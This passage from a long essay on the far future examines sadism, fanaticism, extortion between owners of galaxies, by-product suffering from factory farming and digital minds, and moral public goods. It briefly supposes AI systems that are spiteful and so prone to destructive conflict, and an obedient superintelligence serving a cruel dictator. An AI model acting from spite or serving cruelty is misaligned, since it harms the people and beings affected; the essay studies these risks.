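- *Machiavellianism*, the habit of manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends
- *narcissism*, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration
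- *psychopathy*, a callous and impulsive lack of guilt
- *sadism*, pleasure in other people's pain

The first two often come with an obsession with power, and may help people get it. Where there is no rule of law, anyone reluctant to betray or murder a rival is at a disadvantage.

Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. After a group of men plotted to kill Hitler in 1944, he had their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

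Such people can be hard to spot. Researchers have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, and the cleverest and most patient ones may never end up there. Truman, for example, had the impression that Stalin would stand by his agreements.

The historical evidence is weaker than these examples make it seem. Biographers may look harder for signs of cruelty in a ruler who killed millions than in other rulers. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this, and they think extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than the personalities of individual leaders. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm, which suggests that Stalin's personality mattered too.

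It is also hard to tell how much of these men's cruelty was spite. Terror helped them gain and keep power, and an owner with no rivals would have less use for it. Only the sadism would remain. A sadist's pleasure may depend on how much suffering he can watch. If so, it would be as satiable as his other pleasures and take up little of his fortune. But Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient superintelligent AI and a mind copied into a computer, so that he never died. Nobody would be left to restrain him, and he could go on being cruel for as long as he existed, even if his taste for cruelty were satiable.

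### Harm that people think is right

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* distinguishes a general wish to frustrate others from hatred of a particular group and from *retributivism*, which here means a desire to hurt wrongdoers even when the punishment serves no further purpose. MacAskill's claim that people rarely harm others as an end is most convincing when applied to the general wish to frustrate others. Retributivists believe that a wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself, so they can inflict terrible harm while trying to do good. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* similarly distinguishes sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may believe that inflicting it is morally good.

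This difference affects how many resources they would use. A sadist may eventually have had enough, but somebody who punishes out of duty has no reason to stop while guilty people remain unpunished. The fanaticism essay notes that moral wants generally take more resources than selfish ones, and that most selfish people would presumably be content with a galaxy or two. Moral conviction makes some altruists' values linear in resources, and it could do the same to punishers' values.

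Many people say they favour extreme punishment. A survey reported in the essay asked 3,082 adults in six countries whether people should create a hell if none existed, so that the evil would suffer terribly and without end. The analysis included only the 1,084 people who met its criteria. Among them, 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey agreed, separately chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

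Religious belief can't be the whole explanation, because most people in Britain and China are atheists or agnostics. According to the essay, most religious believers would think it blasphemous for humans to build a hell.

These percentages are probably a poor guide to what people would do. The respondents answered abstract questions online, some perhaps in a hurry, and many contradicted themselves between questions. They also gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement, whereas the students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment had to give up their own money to take any from a stranger. But even if only one in a hundred of those who agreed meant it, that would be one to three people in every thousand. Unlimited altruists would be no more common than that on Forethought's rough guess about linear preferences, with N at 1,000.

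Doing what the respondents say they want would take few resources. One per cent of the people alive today is 80 million, and a single star gives out vastly more power than they could use. If the owner punished only those people, the desire for retribution would be satiable. But a billion years of pain for each of them would add up to 125,000 times the combined lifetimes of everyone alive today, even if everyone lives to 80.

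The number of victims could also rise above 80 million. If the population grew to fill galaxies and the owner still condemned 1% of it, the number of victims would grow in proportion. Fanatical movements also tend to find new enemies. The essay describes *purity spirals*, in which members prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments for more people, as happened in the French Revolution's Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution.

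*Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls people fanatics if they are certain that they are right, divide humanity into the good and the irredeemably evil, and will use any means to win. It judges that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. One reader objected that confident, mainstream worldviews can be just as dangerous, and pointed to the Indonesian mass killings of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. Western powers encouraged those killings and provided intelligence to support them.

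Abundance may make fanaticism more important. In a discussion of the essay, Althaus expects people with plenty of everything to argue less about how to create jobs and more about their ultimate values. Fanatics may refuse to trade or compromise on those values.

Reflection may not help much either. A fanatic who wishes he were a better person may just want to be more devout and less inclined to doubt.

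### Who would stop it

Victims and bystanders usually care more about preventing cruelty than the cruel care about inflicting it, so in principle they could pay the cruel not to do harm. The owner who spends 250,000 units on harm would stop if paid another 250,000, because spending the combined 500,000 on helping people would satisfy her just as much. Her neighbours, with fortunes like hers, would hardly notice the expense. But if her spite were linear and twice as strong as her altruism, they would have to pay her as much as she had planned to spend on harm, which could be nearly her entire fortune.

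Another problem with paying people not to be cruel is that anyone who hears about the payment has a reason to become cruel, or to pretend to be.

People who oppose suffering could bargain without money by letting others colonise space in exchange for stronger protections against suffering, as Tomasik (2011) advises in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. He thinks they have almost no chance of stopping colonisation, but a much better chance of getting part of what they want through a deal.

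Voters could also ban cruelty, or tax themselves to prevent it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how governments can pay for things that many people want a little but nobody would fund alone, such as improvements in animal welfare. It warns that the same methods could serve bad shared goals, such as sadism. Voting protects victims only if they can vote or enough voters care about them. A cruel owner might create her own victims in a distant galaxy, and they would have neither votes nor money.

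Outsiders often fail to step in even when they disapprove. North Korea's economy is worth only about $30 billion a year, yet its government has kept its prison camps, partly because it can threaten enormous damage to anyone who intervenes. Galaxies may be easier to defend than countries. The fanaticism essay adds that people may see interference as a kind of colonialism or doubt that digital minds can suffer. Victims have rarely managed to free themselves from the worst regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

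More hopefully, cruel people may lose the competition for resources because others won't want to work with them. Nazi Germany rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics" and drove out Jewish scientists, some of whom helped its enemies defeat it. Fanatics of different kinds tend to hate one another, as well as the moderates who might have been their allies. Liberal democracies can form broader alliances, and they produce about 75% of the world's economic output.

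These disadvantages take time to have an effect. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons by letting its scientists think freely about physics and by stealing secrets. More importantly, kind people gain an advantage from cooperation only while owners need each other. An owner who already holds her galaxies securely doesn't need allies, so she may face the least pressure to be decent when her surplus is largest.

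### Threats

An owner can also have a reason to hurt others without spite. Forethought imagines Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources, which she would use for something he considers worthless.

Suppose Bob would give Alice as many as ten galaxies to stop her from filling one with mistreated animals, if he were sure she would otherwise do it. If he cared ten times as much, he would give as many as a hundred. Alice therefore has a reason to threaten Bob but not Carol, who is just as rich and would give nothing because she doesn't care about animals.

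If Bob gives Alice the ten galaxies, the animals are safe, but she fills the galaxies with monuments instead of the good lives he would have created there. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Forethought points out that, either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

A threat can be worth making even if it usually fails. Suppose Alice demands ten galaxies from Bob and must use up one of her own to carry out the threat whenever he refuses. She gains on average as long as he gives in more than one time in eleven. If many owners made such threats, there could be almost ten episodes of mistreatment for every threat that succeeded.

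However, once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by using up a galaxy to hurt animals she doesn't care about. Bob knows this, so he may not believe her. She might carry out the threat anyway, either to make her next one more convincing or because she had bound herself to it in advance. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help people who want to trade but don't trust each other. The same technology could make threats believable.

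Spite also makes threats more believable, because a spiteful owner gets some satisfaction from carrying them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that spite could make AIs more likely to fight a destructive conflict rather than settle it peacefully. Fanatics have a similar advantage, according to the fanaticism essay. If a fanatic thinks you deserve to suffer, you will find his threats to hurt you more credible than his promises to keep a bargain.

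Bob's best defence is a reputation for never giving in. If Alice is certain that he won't pay, she has no reason to threaten him. But he needs that reputation before she makes a threat, and if he is known for loving animals, he may struggle to convince anyone that he would let them suffer. If Alice wrongly doubts him, the animals suffer. Owners could instead agree on laws against threats, but Forethought isn't confident that everyone would accept such laws or that they would last.

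Forethought concludes that even a small chance of threats being carried out could greatly reduce the expected value of a future in which many groups bargain with each other. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and some bad things may also take far fewer resources to create than the good things needed to outweigh them. If carrying out threats does 99 times as much harm per unit of resources as the best use does good, spending 1% of all resources on it would cancel out the value of the other 99%, even if owners spent that 99% perfectly. If owners spent a large fraction of their resources carrying out threats, most of the value could be lost even on views that don't give bad things extra weight.

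The people with the best values could lose heavily even if nobody carried out a threat. They may be less willing than others to make threats, so extortion would gradually transfer their resources to people who care less.

Forethought thinks preventing such threats is worth considerable effort and sacrifice, but says it hasn't studied the problem in depth. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

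Having more owners reduces the danger from a cruel ruler but increases the danger from threats. A single owner of everything would have nobody to extort and nobody to fear, but nobody could intervene if that owner were cruel. Dividing the resources among a million owners would limit the harm any one sadist could do, but an extortionist could threaten any of the other owners.

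## Harm that nobody intends

A Dutch farmer who keeps 90,000 chickens in a shed does it to sell chicken, not because he hates them or wants to use them to threaten anybody. Their suffering is *by-product harm*, which is suffering caused by an activity aimed at something else.

West thinks technology will do away with most harm of this kind. His argument runs:

1. People are generally lazy rather than evil.
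2. So there will be suffering in the future only where it saves people effort.
3. The most efficient ways of doing things don't seem to involve suffering.
4. So better technology will move people towards methods without it.
5. People are also willing to make a small effort to reduce suffering.
6. Better technology will shrink the effort required.
7. So the future will contain less net suffering.
8. So the future will be good.

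Steps 1 to 4 make up the efficiency argument. Steps 5 and 6, the effort argument, need weak altruism.

### Chickens, mules and slaves

West used to be pessimistic because of farm animals. American farms kill about ten billion land animals a year, roughly 30 for each American, and science seemed to have made the animals' lives worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outside because birds kept indoors developed vitamin D deficiencies. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep the birds inside, and antibiotics let them crowd the birds together until the average chicken had 67 square inches of space, about two-thirds of a sheet of paper.

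West's acquaintance answered that people had wanted an easy way to get meat, not cruelty. If growing meat without a conscious animal became even easier, they would do that instead, just as they replaced horses and mules with cars and trucks. West explains slavery the same way. Slave owners wanted labour, and only conscious beings could supply it. But ploughing a field or harvesting cocoa doesn't require consciousness, so a robot could do it. He suggests that the United States outlawed slavery because industrialisation had made it unnecessary across much of the country.

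Several readers doubted this history. One reader thought moral concern usually comes first, since abolitionists objected to slavery on principle and people upset by factory farms started the work on cultivated meat. Another put the number of slaves in the world today at about 30 million, compared with 3 million in the United States at its peak. A third disliked the word "lazy", because somebody had to go to the trouble of rebuilding chicken houses to give each bird even less space. That seems right, and it means that a method's total cost matters, not how much effort it saves.

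The last two steps also have problems. If suffering fell to a thousandth of its present share of all experience while the population grew a millionfold, total suffering would rise a thousandfold. After a reader made this point, West changed step 7 to refer to *net* suffering. He had also assumed that steady improvement would eventually make the world good, but he recognised in the discussion that a world can keep improving and level off while it is still bad.

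### Whether suffering is inefficient

Buhler (2023) made the most direct attack on step 3 in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*. He argues that machines replaced slaves and mules because human and animal bodies have physical limits, not because slaves and mules suffered. If the mules had been unconscious but otherwise identical, trucks would still have replaced them. A digital mind wouldn't have a mule's limits, so the replacement of mules is a poor guide to what happens to digital minds.

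West replied with the example of quicksort, a fast method for sorting lists on a computer. He was fairly confident that quicksort doesn't suffer, and that a sorting program that did suffer would be slower. He didn't know whether the same holds for more complicated programs, but thought Buhler shouldn't be more than 90% sure that it doesn't. Buhler was sympathetic, but thought the example showed at most that suffering is a poor way to motivate a program. Some uses need a suffering mind for other reasons, such as experiments on how sentient beings respond.

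Suffering may be useful, even as a motive. One of West's readers suggested that it may be linked to learning, and another that people might use it to motivate or punish digital workers. West first said he would be surprised if learning required suffering. Buhler reports that six years later, West was more worried that suffering could be useful. His example was a machine that makes paperclips most efficiently because it is really sad about the lack of them.

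A commenter on Buhler's post suggested that pain is inefficient because animals in severe pain get injured and produce less. Buhler answered that the injuries, not the pain, reduce output. In chicken farming, even injuries can be worth tolerating. According to Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment*, 3.5% of conventional Dutch chickens die before slaughter, compared with 2.5% of a slower-growing breed with more room. Conventional flocks also need 10 to 12 daily doses of antibiotics per bird, while slower-growing flocks need fewer than two. The conventional birds are still cheaper to raise, partly because they need only 1.55 kg of feed to gain a kilogram, while the slower-growing birds need 1.77 kg. As Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* explains, breeders made chickens more efficient in ways that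 harmed their welfare.

Technology has made some suffering unnecessary and some profitable, and there's little reason to expect either tendency to prevail with minds that nobody has built yet. Buhler accepts the effort argument but thinks it is weak by itself. Much then depends on how much people will pay.

### What people pay to spare a chicken

Farmers slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, or nearly 11 for each human, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). The number rose 1.85% from the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that about 74% of land livestock are on factory farms, or about 23 billion animals at any one time. Farmed fish may add another 111 billion, with estimates ranging from 39 to 216 billion. In the United States, one of the richest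 countries in the world, 99% of livestock are on factory farms, which suggests that wealth by itself doesn't make people considerate.

Better conditions for chickens aren't ruinously expensive. The European Chicken Commitment's standards require slower-growing breeds, more space and natural light. According to a study summarised by Faunalytics, meeting them would add 18.5% to the cost of raising a chicken and 19% to the cost of processed meat in the six countries covered. The poultry industry's estimate is about twice as high. A study for the trade association AVEC (2024) estimates that a kilogram of meat would cost €2.77 instead of €2.02, or 37.5% more. The estimates differ partly because slower-growing birds yield less meat for their weight, and AVEC's secretary general told Poultry News that companies sell meat, not live animals.

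Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare*, estimate that switching breeds would spare each bird 15 to 100 hours of suffering for about $1 more per kilogram of meat, as Sentient Media reports. A 2.8 kg bird yields about 1.4 kg of meat at AVEC's rate, so preventing an hour of suffering costs about 1 to 9 cents.

Economists have better evidence on willingness to pay for eggs than for chicken meat. The agricultural economist Lusk (2018) projected how many Americans would choose cage-free eggs over ordinary ones at different prices:

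| Extra price per dozen | Eggs identical otherwise | Ordinary eggs white, with "natural" and omega-3 labels; cage-free eggs brown |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | 64% | 41% |
| $0.50 | 45% | 31% |
| $1.00 | 33% | 26% |

A third of shoppers paying an extra dollar is evidence for step 5. But a third or more would still choose ordinary eggs at the same price, and a white shell with a couple of labels sways more shoppers than a 50-cent discount. Someone who doesn't care about hens has no reason to choose eggs from better-treated ones unless those eggs are cheaper or better. Caputo (2023) found that 55% of American consumers choose mainly by price and don't distinguish between caged and cage-free eggs.

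People are more generous as voters than as shoppers. Before California's 2008 referendum, cage-free and organic eggs together made up less than 10% of the state's egg sales, yet 63.5% of voters chose to ban eggs from caged hens (Malone 2016). After the law took effect in 2015, Californians paid between 48 cents and $1.08 more for a dozen eggs.

The voters may have been different people from the shoppers, since vegans vote but don't buy eggs. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having the same people both choose a snack, with real food and money, and vote on a ban. According to Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop*, 80% of people switched sides between the two decisions. The experiment weakly supported the idea that shoppers don't realise what they are buying, which would fit with the dictators who didn't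 click to see a stranger's payments.

Dutch shops chose higher-welfare chicken on behalf of all their customers, including those who had never thought about chickens. *Broiler flocks in production systems with slower-growing breeds and reduced stocking density* describes how Dutch chains began developing their own welfare standards for chicken in 2012 and now sell only meat from slower-growing birds. In 2021 the chains agreed to go further by moving all their fresh chicken to a one-star animal welfare label during 2023, according to *Welfare, environmental impact and economy of broiler chicken production*.

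Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, would be a purer test of West's efficiency argument, because it could win on price alone. Singapore approved the first sales in 2020 and the United States followed in 2023, but the slaughter figures for 2024 show no sign that it is displacing farms. West worried that opponents of genetically modified food might turn against it out of a misguided attachment to nature, and something similar has happened. Italy banned it in 2023, and Florida and Alabama did so in 2024, so a lower price can't help it replace farmed meat in those places.

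### Why wealth alone doesn't make prevention cheap

By-product harm grows with whatever causes it, and so does the cost of avoiding it. Step 6 should therefore not be read as a claim about wealth, even though an owner of galaxies could pay 19% more for chicken without noticing.

Suppose harmless methods use 1% more resources for everything an owner does. If her projects use 1,000 galaxies, switching to harmless methods takes about ten more galaxies' worth of resources. If they use 100,000, it takes about 1,000 more. The amount she gives up grows with the size of her projects, whereas the AI that considered sparing Earth had only one planet to leave alone, however much else it owned.

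Let p be the extra cost of the harmless method, as a fraction of the cost of the harmful one. Let c be how much she minds the suffering caused by one unit of her project, as a fraction of how much she values that unit. A unit of resources spent the harmful way is worth 1 − c to her. Spent the harmless way, it produces less but hurts nobody, and is worth 1/(1 + p). She prefers the harmless method when

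c > p/(1 + p).

Her wealth doesn't affect her choice. If harmlessness costs 1% more, she will choose it only if she minds the suffering at least about 1% as much as she values the project. If it costs 18.5% more, the farm-level figure for chickens, she has to mind the suffering about 16% as much. If c is a millionth, she will accept an extra cost of at most about a millionth, whether she has one galaxy or all 20 billion.

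That calculation assumes that her preference for the project is linear. If it has diminishing returns, greater wealth can lead her to avoid causing suffering. Suppose her satisfaction from the project is the logarithm of its size, while each unit of suffering subtracts a fixed amount, c, from her score. She then uses only the harmless method once her budget reaches p/c units. With p at 1% and c at a millionth, that is 10,000 units, a tiny fraction of the budget of someone who owns galaxies.

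People who eat meat are probably more like this second owner, since they only want so much food. If they were rich enough, they might well pay for chicken raised more humanely. But the first owner is more likely to use most of a huge fortune. Someone who wants unlimited monuments or copies of herself keeps building, and getting richer never makes her more willing to build considerately.

However, some prevention only has to be developed once, such as a way to make game characters behave as if they were in pain without feeling any. If the new characters take no more computing power than the old ones, the owner's cost is fixed, while the suffering it prevents grows with her games. If c is a millionth and development costs a million units, the work is worthwhile to her once the games use more than 10¹² units. For software, then, abundance might have the effect West hoped for, even if the owner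 cares very little.

The owner's other altruistic goals can also keep her from preventing the harm. Raising chickens to the European standard increases greenhouse gas emissions by 6% at the farm and land use by 14%, according to Faunalytics, because the birds eat more. A person who cares about both chickens and the climate might reasonably hesitate. An owner with a million altruistic projects would face many such conflicts, and would have to weigh the creatures harmed against all the others she wanted to help.

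### Tomasik's routes to vast suffering

Space has no chicken farms, so future by-product harm would have to come from somewhere else. Tomasik describes several routes.

People might spread wild animals to other planets, either by making the planets habitable or by sending capsules of simple life to evolve there. Some people consider this a duty, but Tomasik considers it terrible because most wild animals die painfully soon after birth. The people responsible might mean well but care more about nature as a whole than about the animals in it. When one of West's readers raised this danger, West asked whether conservationists would, on reflection, still favour conservation where it conflicted with preventing suffering. The reader guessed that they wouldn't, but they might change their minds only after the animals were already there.

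Humans could also relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets, which the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik doubts that these missions would prevent as much suffering as spreading life to new planets would cause. Nobody has found any alien animals to rescue, and more planets could probably support life than already have it. But he also thinks the question may be moot, because making a planet habitable takes thousands of years, while digital intelligence, which doesn't need habitable planets, should arrive within a few hundred.

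His remaining routes to unintended harm therefore involve computers. Owners might simulate nature for its beauty, or rerun evolution many times to estimate what kinds of aliens exist. An AI preparing for war might simulate huge numbers of battles in enough detail that the simulated soldiers could feel their wounds. Useful software might also contain what Tomasik calls *suffering subroutines*, small programs that learn from reward and punishment and resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still need scientists, engineers and factory managers of some kind, so it might run such programs too.

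Tomasik gives about a 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents. (He counts only suffering, not happiness.) His main reason is the amount of energy available. An owner who collected all of the Sun's light would have over two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. If she used it for computation, total suffering would rise unless each unit of energy supported less than a two-billionth as much suffering as it does on Earth.

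This argument is strong if many useful programs can suffer, but if almost none can, suffering per unit of energy could easily be that low. Nobody knows how to tell which is true, and the 70% estimate depends more on that unknown than on anything measurable.

Colonisation could also reduce suffering by keeping out somebody worse. Tomasik imagines that humane colonisers would cause half as much suffering as aliens who would otherwise take the same region. In that case, humans should go if the chance of such aliens is above 50%. But if there is an even chance that something as harsh as the aliens takes control of Earth's expansion, the threshold rises to 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens are coming.

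West gave Buhler a different reply to scenarios like these. He said a few plausible examples of useful suffering aren't enough to make the future bad overall, because that would require most computation to involve suffering. But suffering can outweigh happiness even if most computation involves neither. If 1% of computation involves suffering, 0.5% involves equally intense happiness and the rest feels like nothing, there is twice as much suffering as happiness.

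### Paying to make up for it

Carl Shulman, who imagined the race between Eudaimonians and Locusts, had a more hopeful answer. He pointed out that people like to compensate for their moral failings, by buying carbon offsets or, in earlier centuries, Catholic indulgences, which promised to reduce the punishment for sins. If creating happiness took few resources, people who ran cruel games or simulations could create some to make up for the harm.

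Offsetting the harm might take very few resources, because nobody designs a game to produce as much suffering as possible, whereas computers could be designed to produce nothing but happiness. Suppose an owner of 1,000 galaxies uses ten of them for historical games, and a galaxy of purpose-built computers would produce 1,000 times as much happiness as a galaxy of games produces suffering. She could then offset all the suffering with a hundredth of a galaxy. If making the games harmless took 1% more resources, preventing the suffering would take a tenth of a galaxy, ten times as much as offsetting it.

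If an owner values happy strangers less than monuments, and both wants are linear, she won't give up a hundredth of a galaxy to create happy strangers for their own sake. She will create them as an offset only if she feels worse about suffering she has caused than about happiness she has failed to create. Many people seem to feel that way, which is why offsets exist. But guilt depends on knowing about the harm, and an owner who has never asked whether her game characters feel anything doesn't know that she has anything to offset.

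Indulgences are also a bad precedent for offsets. They may have eased the buyers' consciences, but they did nothing for the people the buyers had wronged. Someone who buys an offset to feel forgiven has little reason to check that it works. In the discussion with Shulman, one commenter complained that most people he had spoken to were indifferent to suffering they would cause only indirectly. His experience was probably not unusual, given the 55% of consumers who buy eggs by price.

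The same commenter worried that the machines used for space expansion might suffer. A probe that ran out of energy might feel something like starvation, and a great many probes could fail. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, and that factories don't do much computing for their size. The commenter later thought he had probably been too pessimistic, at least about a future in which the probes' eventual purpose was to create happy beings.

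Shulman's argument doesn't require everyone to feel guilty, because a passionate minority could offset other people's harm as well as their own. If one owner in a thousand is such an altruist and all are equally rich, she has 0.1% of the resources. At the rate in the example, she could offset the suffering even if the other 999 used all their resources on cruel games. If the games produced a tenth as much suffering as the best computers could produce happiness with the same resources, instead of a thousandth, she could offset only about 1% of the suffering.

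She could also cover only about 1% at the original rate if it took a hundred units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering. She would have offset nothing in the view of somebody who counts only suffering, as Tomasik does in his 70% estimate. The characters in the games would be in as much pain as before, while somebody else was very happy. To help the characters themselves, she would have to pay the players to change their games.

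## Many owners who each care a little

If one rich altruist pays the owners of cruel games to make the games painless, every other owner who minds the suffering a little gets what they wanted without paying. Leaving others to pay for a good that one also wants is called *free-riding*, and it is possible only when there is more than one owner.

A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, and that benefits all of them once it exists, no matter who paid for it. A painless game is a small example, and an end to poverty or factory farming would be a larger one.

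The owner who scored a galaxy of monuments at 51 and a galaxy of happy strangers at 49 gave strangers nothing, however rich she was. Suppose she has a neighbour with the same tastes. Each owns 1,000 galaxies, and neither cares about the other's monuments. If they act separately, they both build monuments and score 51,000 each. If they both fill their galaxies with strangers, they score 98,000 each, because each cares about the strangers in the other's galaxies as much as those in their own. So an agreement between just two owners can lead them to use all 2,000 galaxies for strangers instead of monuments.

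Unfortunately, each would do even better by cheating. If she builds monuments while he keeps his word, she scores 100,000 and he scores 49,000.

### Friedman's charity and Christiano's nobles

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman (1962) described the problem for charity. Poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally whether he or someone else relieved it. He thought people might all be "willing to contribute to the relief of poverty, provided everyone else did", and might give less without that assurance. Public pressure can provide the assurance in a small community, but this is much harder in a large, impersonal society. Friedman was suspicious of most government programmes, but he accepted this as a reason for the state to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living.

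Christiano (2020) named the idea in *Moral public goods*. He was answering the claim, which Forethought traces to David Friedman, that if almost everyone wants the hungry fed, some kind person will feed them without the government's help.

Christiano imagines a kingdom with 1,000 nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together, so he cares about any one peasant a millionth as much as about himself. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. Giving a coin to a peasant is therefore worth a hundredth as much to the noble (10,000 times a millionth) as keeping it, and he would rather keep it.

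A tax of one coin on every noble would cost each noble one coin and give the peasants 1,000. By a noble's own values, that does ten times as much good as keeping his coin. He should keep supporting higher taxes until the peasants as a group have as much as the nobles. That would take 45% of the nobles' income and raise each peasant's income to 5.5 times what it was.

Each noble gives nothing as an individual but votes to give away nearly half his income, even though his preferences are the same in both cases.

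### Ten billion people with $100 trillion

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, applies this idea to owners of distant resources. Someone who owns a galaxy she will never visit gets mostly moral or ideological satisfaction from it, so moral public goods could matter much more in the distant future than now.

In the paper's main model, there are ten billion people and $100 trillion, and each person's utility is

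√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here x is what she spends on basics, such as food and shelter, and y is what she spends on private projects that nobody else values, such as copies of herself. g is what everyone spends in total on a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people. She values a dollar of private projects five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good.

If she rules alone and owns everything, she buys basics until their marginal utility, 1/(2√x), falls to the 0.025 she would get from private projects, which happens at x = 400. She spends the remaining $100 trillion or so on private projects, because a dollar of the shared good would add only 5 × 10⁻¹² to her score.

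If ten billion people divide the money equally and act separately, each has $10,000 and makes the same comparison. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects. Together they spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on private projects and nothing on the shared good.

Now suppose the owners agree that whenever one of them pays a dollar towards the shared good, all the others do too. Each dollar an owner pays then results in ten billion dollars of total spending on the shared good, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her score. That is twice what a dollar spent on private projects would add, so she gives those up. She also cuts her spending on basics to x = 100, where their marginal utility is 0.05. Together, the owners spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on the shared good.

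By her own values, each person is almost twice as well off with the agreement as without it, but she would be better off still if only the others kept to it:

| Her score | The others pay | The others don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | 505 | 10 |
| She doesn't pay | 755 | 260 |

Whatever the others do, she scores about 250 more by not paying. If everyone reasons this way, each scores 260 instead of 505.

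The agreement also needs enough people. If only four billion could take part, a dollar from each would add 0.02 to her score, less than the 0.025 from private projects. They would then spend nothing on the shared good. With six billion, it would add 0.03, and they would give up private projects altogether. Forethought thinks people might plausibly value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, and that a ratio of a few billion is somewhat plausible.

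Once there are enough people, caring more about the shared good adds little to what they spend on it. If all ten billion cared ten times as much, they would spend $99.99 trillion instead of $99 trillion. But if they cared a third as much, even a perfect agreement would produce nothing.

All this assumes that people care about what happens rather than about having helped. Forethought counts the warm glow of giving as a private good, since only the donor feels it. A donor can get enough warm glow, which seemed to weaken the cheap altruism argument, but people who want it can't free-ride because nobody else's gift can supply it. Warm glow may be one reason so many people give to charity today without any agreement to do so.

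### When one ruler would give more

In the main model, a ruler gives no more than ten billion people acting separately. Other preferences can make the ruler much more generous, and Forethought checks several kinds. The table applies formulas of these kinds to the same ten billion people and $100 trillion, and shows how much they would spend on the shared good:

| Each person's utility | One ruler | Acting separately | With an agreement |
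|---|---|---|---|
| √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g | nothing | nothing | $99 trillion |
| √x + 0.001√g | $100 million | 1 cent | $99.99 trillion |
| ln x + 0.01 ln g | $990 billion | $100 | $990 billion |
| ln x + 0.01 ln (own gift) | $990 billion | $990 billion | $990 billion |
| min(x, 9,000) + 10⁻¹¹g | almost $100 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |

In the second row, private wants have diminishing returns. A ruler soon works through the most satisfying personal purchases, while ten billion people each have to start from the beginning. The ruler therefore has more reason to give than they do separately. An agreement more than makes up for this, because it makes each person's dollar bring ten billion dollars to the shared good. (Taken literally, the formula would have everyone living on a dollar. It is no guide to how much food people need.)

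The third row describes the woman from Case 2, who gave about 1% of any fortune when she was the only donor. Ten billion copies of her with $10,000 each would give $100 in total, or a millionth of a cent each, because once the total reaches $100, each would rather keep her next dollar than give it.

If the copies each cared about the size of their own gift, as in the fourth row, they would give $990 billion even without an agreement. Forethought thinks people today behave roughly like this, because those who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. Similarly, the donors to the American civil liberties charity gave no more when the match was more generous. An agreement works by making the shared good cheaper, so it doesn't affect people who spend a fixed share whatever the price, and neither does the number of owners.

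In the last row, each person wants only $9,000 worth of private goods, but wants those far more than the shared good. A ruler takes $9,000 and gives away the rest. Ten billion people take $90 trillion before any of them gives anything. An agreement doesn't help because the shared good still adds only 0.1 per dollar to a person's score, compared with 1 for private goods. In this case, having one person own everything would be better, at least for the shared good.

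So spreading resources widely helps most when people can act together, and it can do serious damage when they can't. Forethought found no case where the ability to coordinate reduced spending on the shared good, though it is unsure what preferences people will have and may have missed a common kind. The formulas also leave out the possibility of sadism, which is much more dangerous in a single ruler.

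### Shared goals that aren't worth sharing

An agreement can fund anything that enough people want, including things Forethought considers bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, or worthless, such as keeping vast regions of space as nature preserves. In either case, Forethought would prefer that people had failed to agree and spent the resources on themselves. It doesn't expect these losses to outweigh the benefits of agreements, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

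If ten billion people each hated a different neighbour, an agreement wouldn't give any of them ten billion times as much revenge. But if a billion people shared a faint desire to see the same group suffer, they could pay for its suffering together, even if none of them would have given up a dollar for it alone. More than a tenth of respondents in the survey about creating a hell expressed roughly this kind of wish, so such a coalition is at least conceivable. Other people might outvote or outbid it, but agreements would help both sides.

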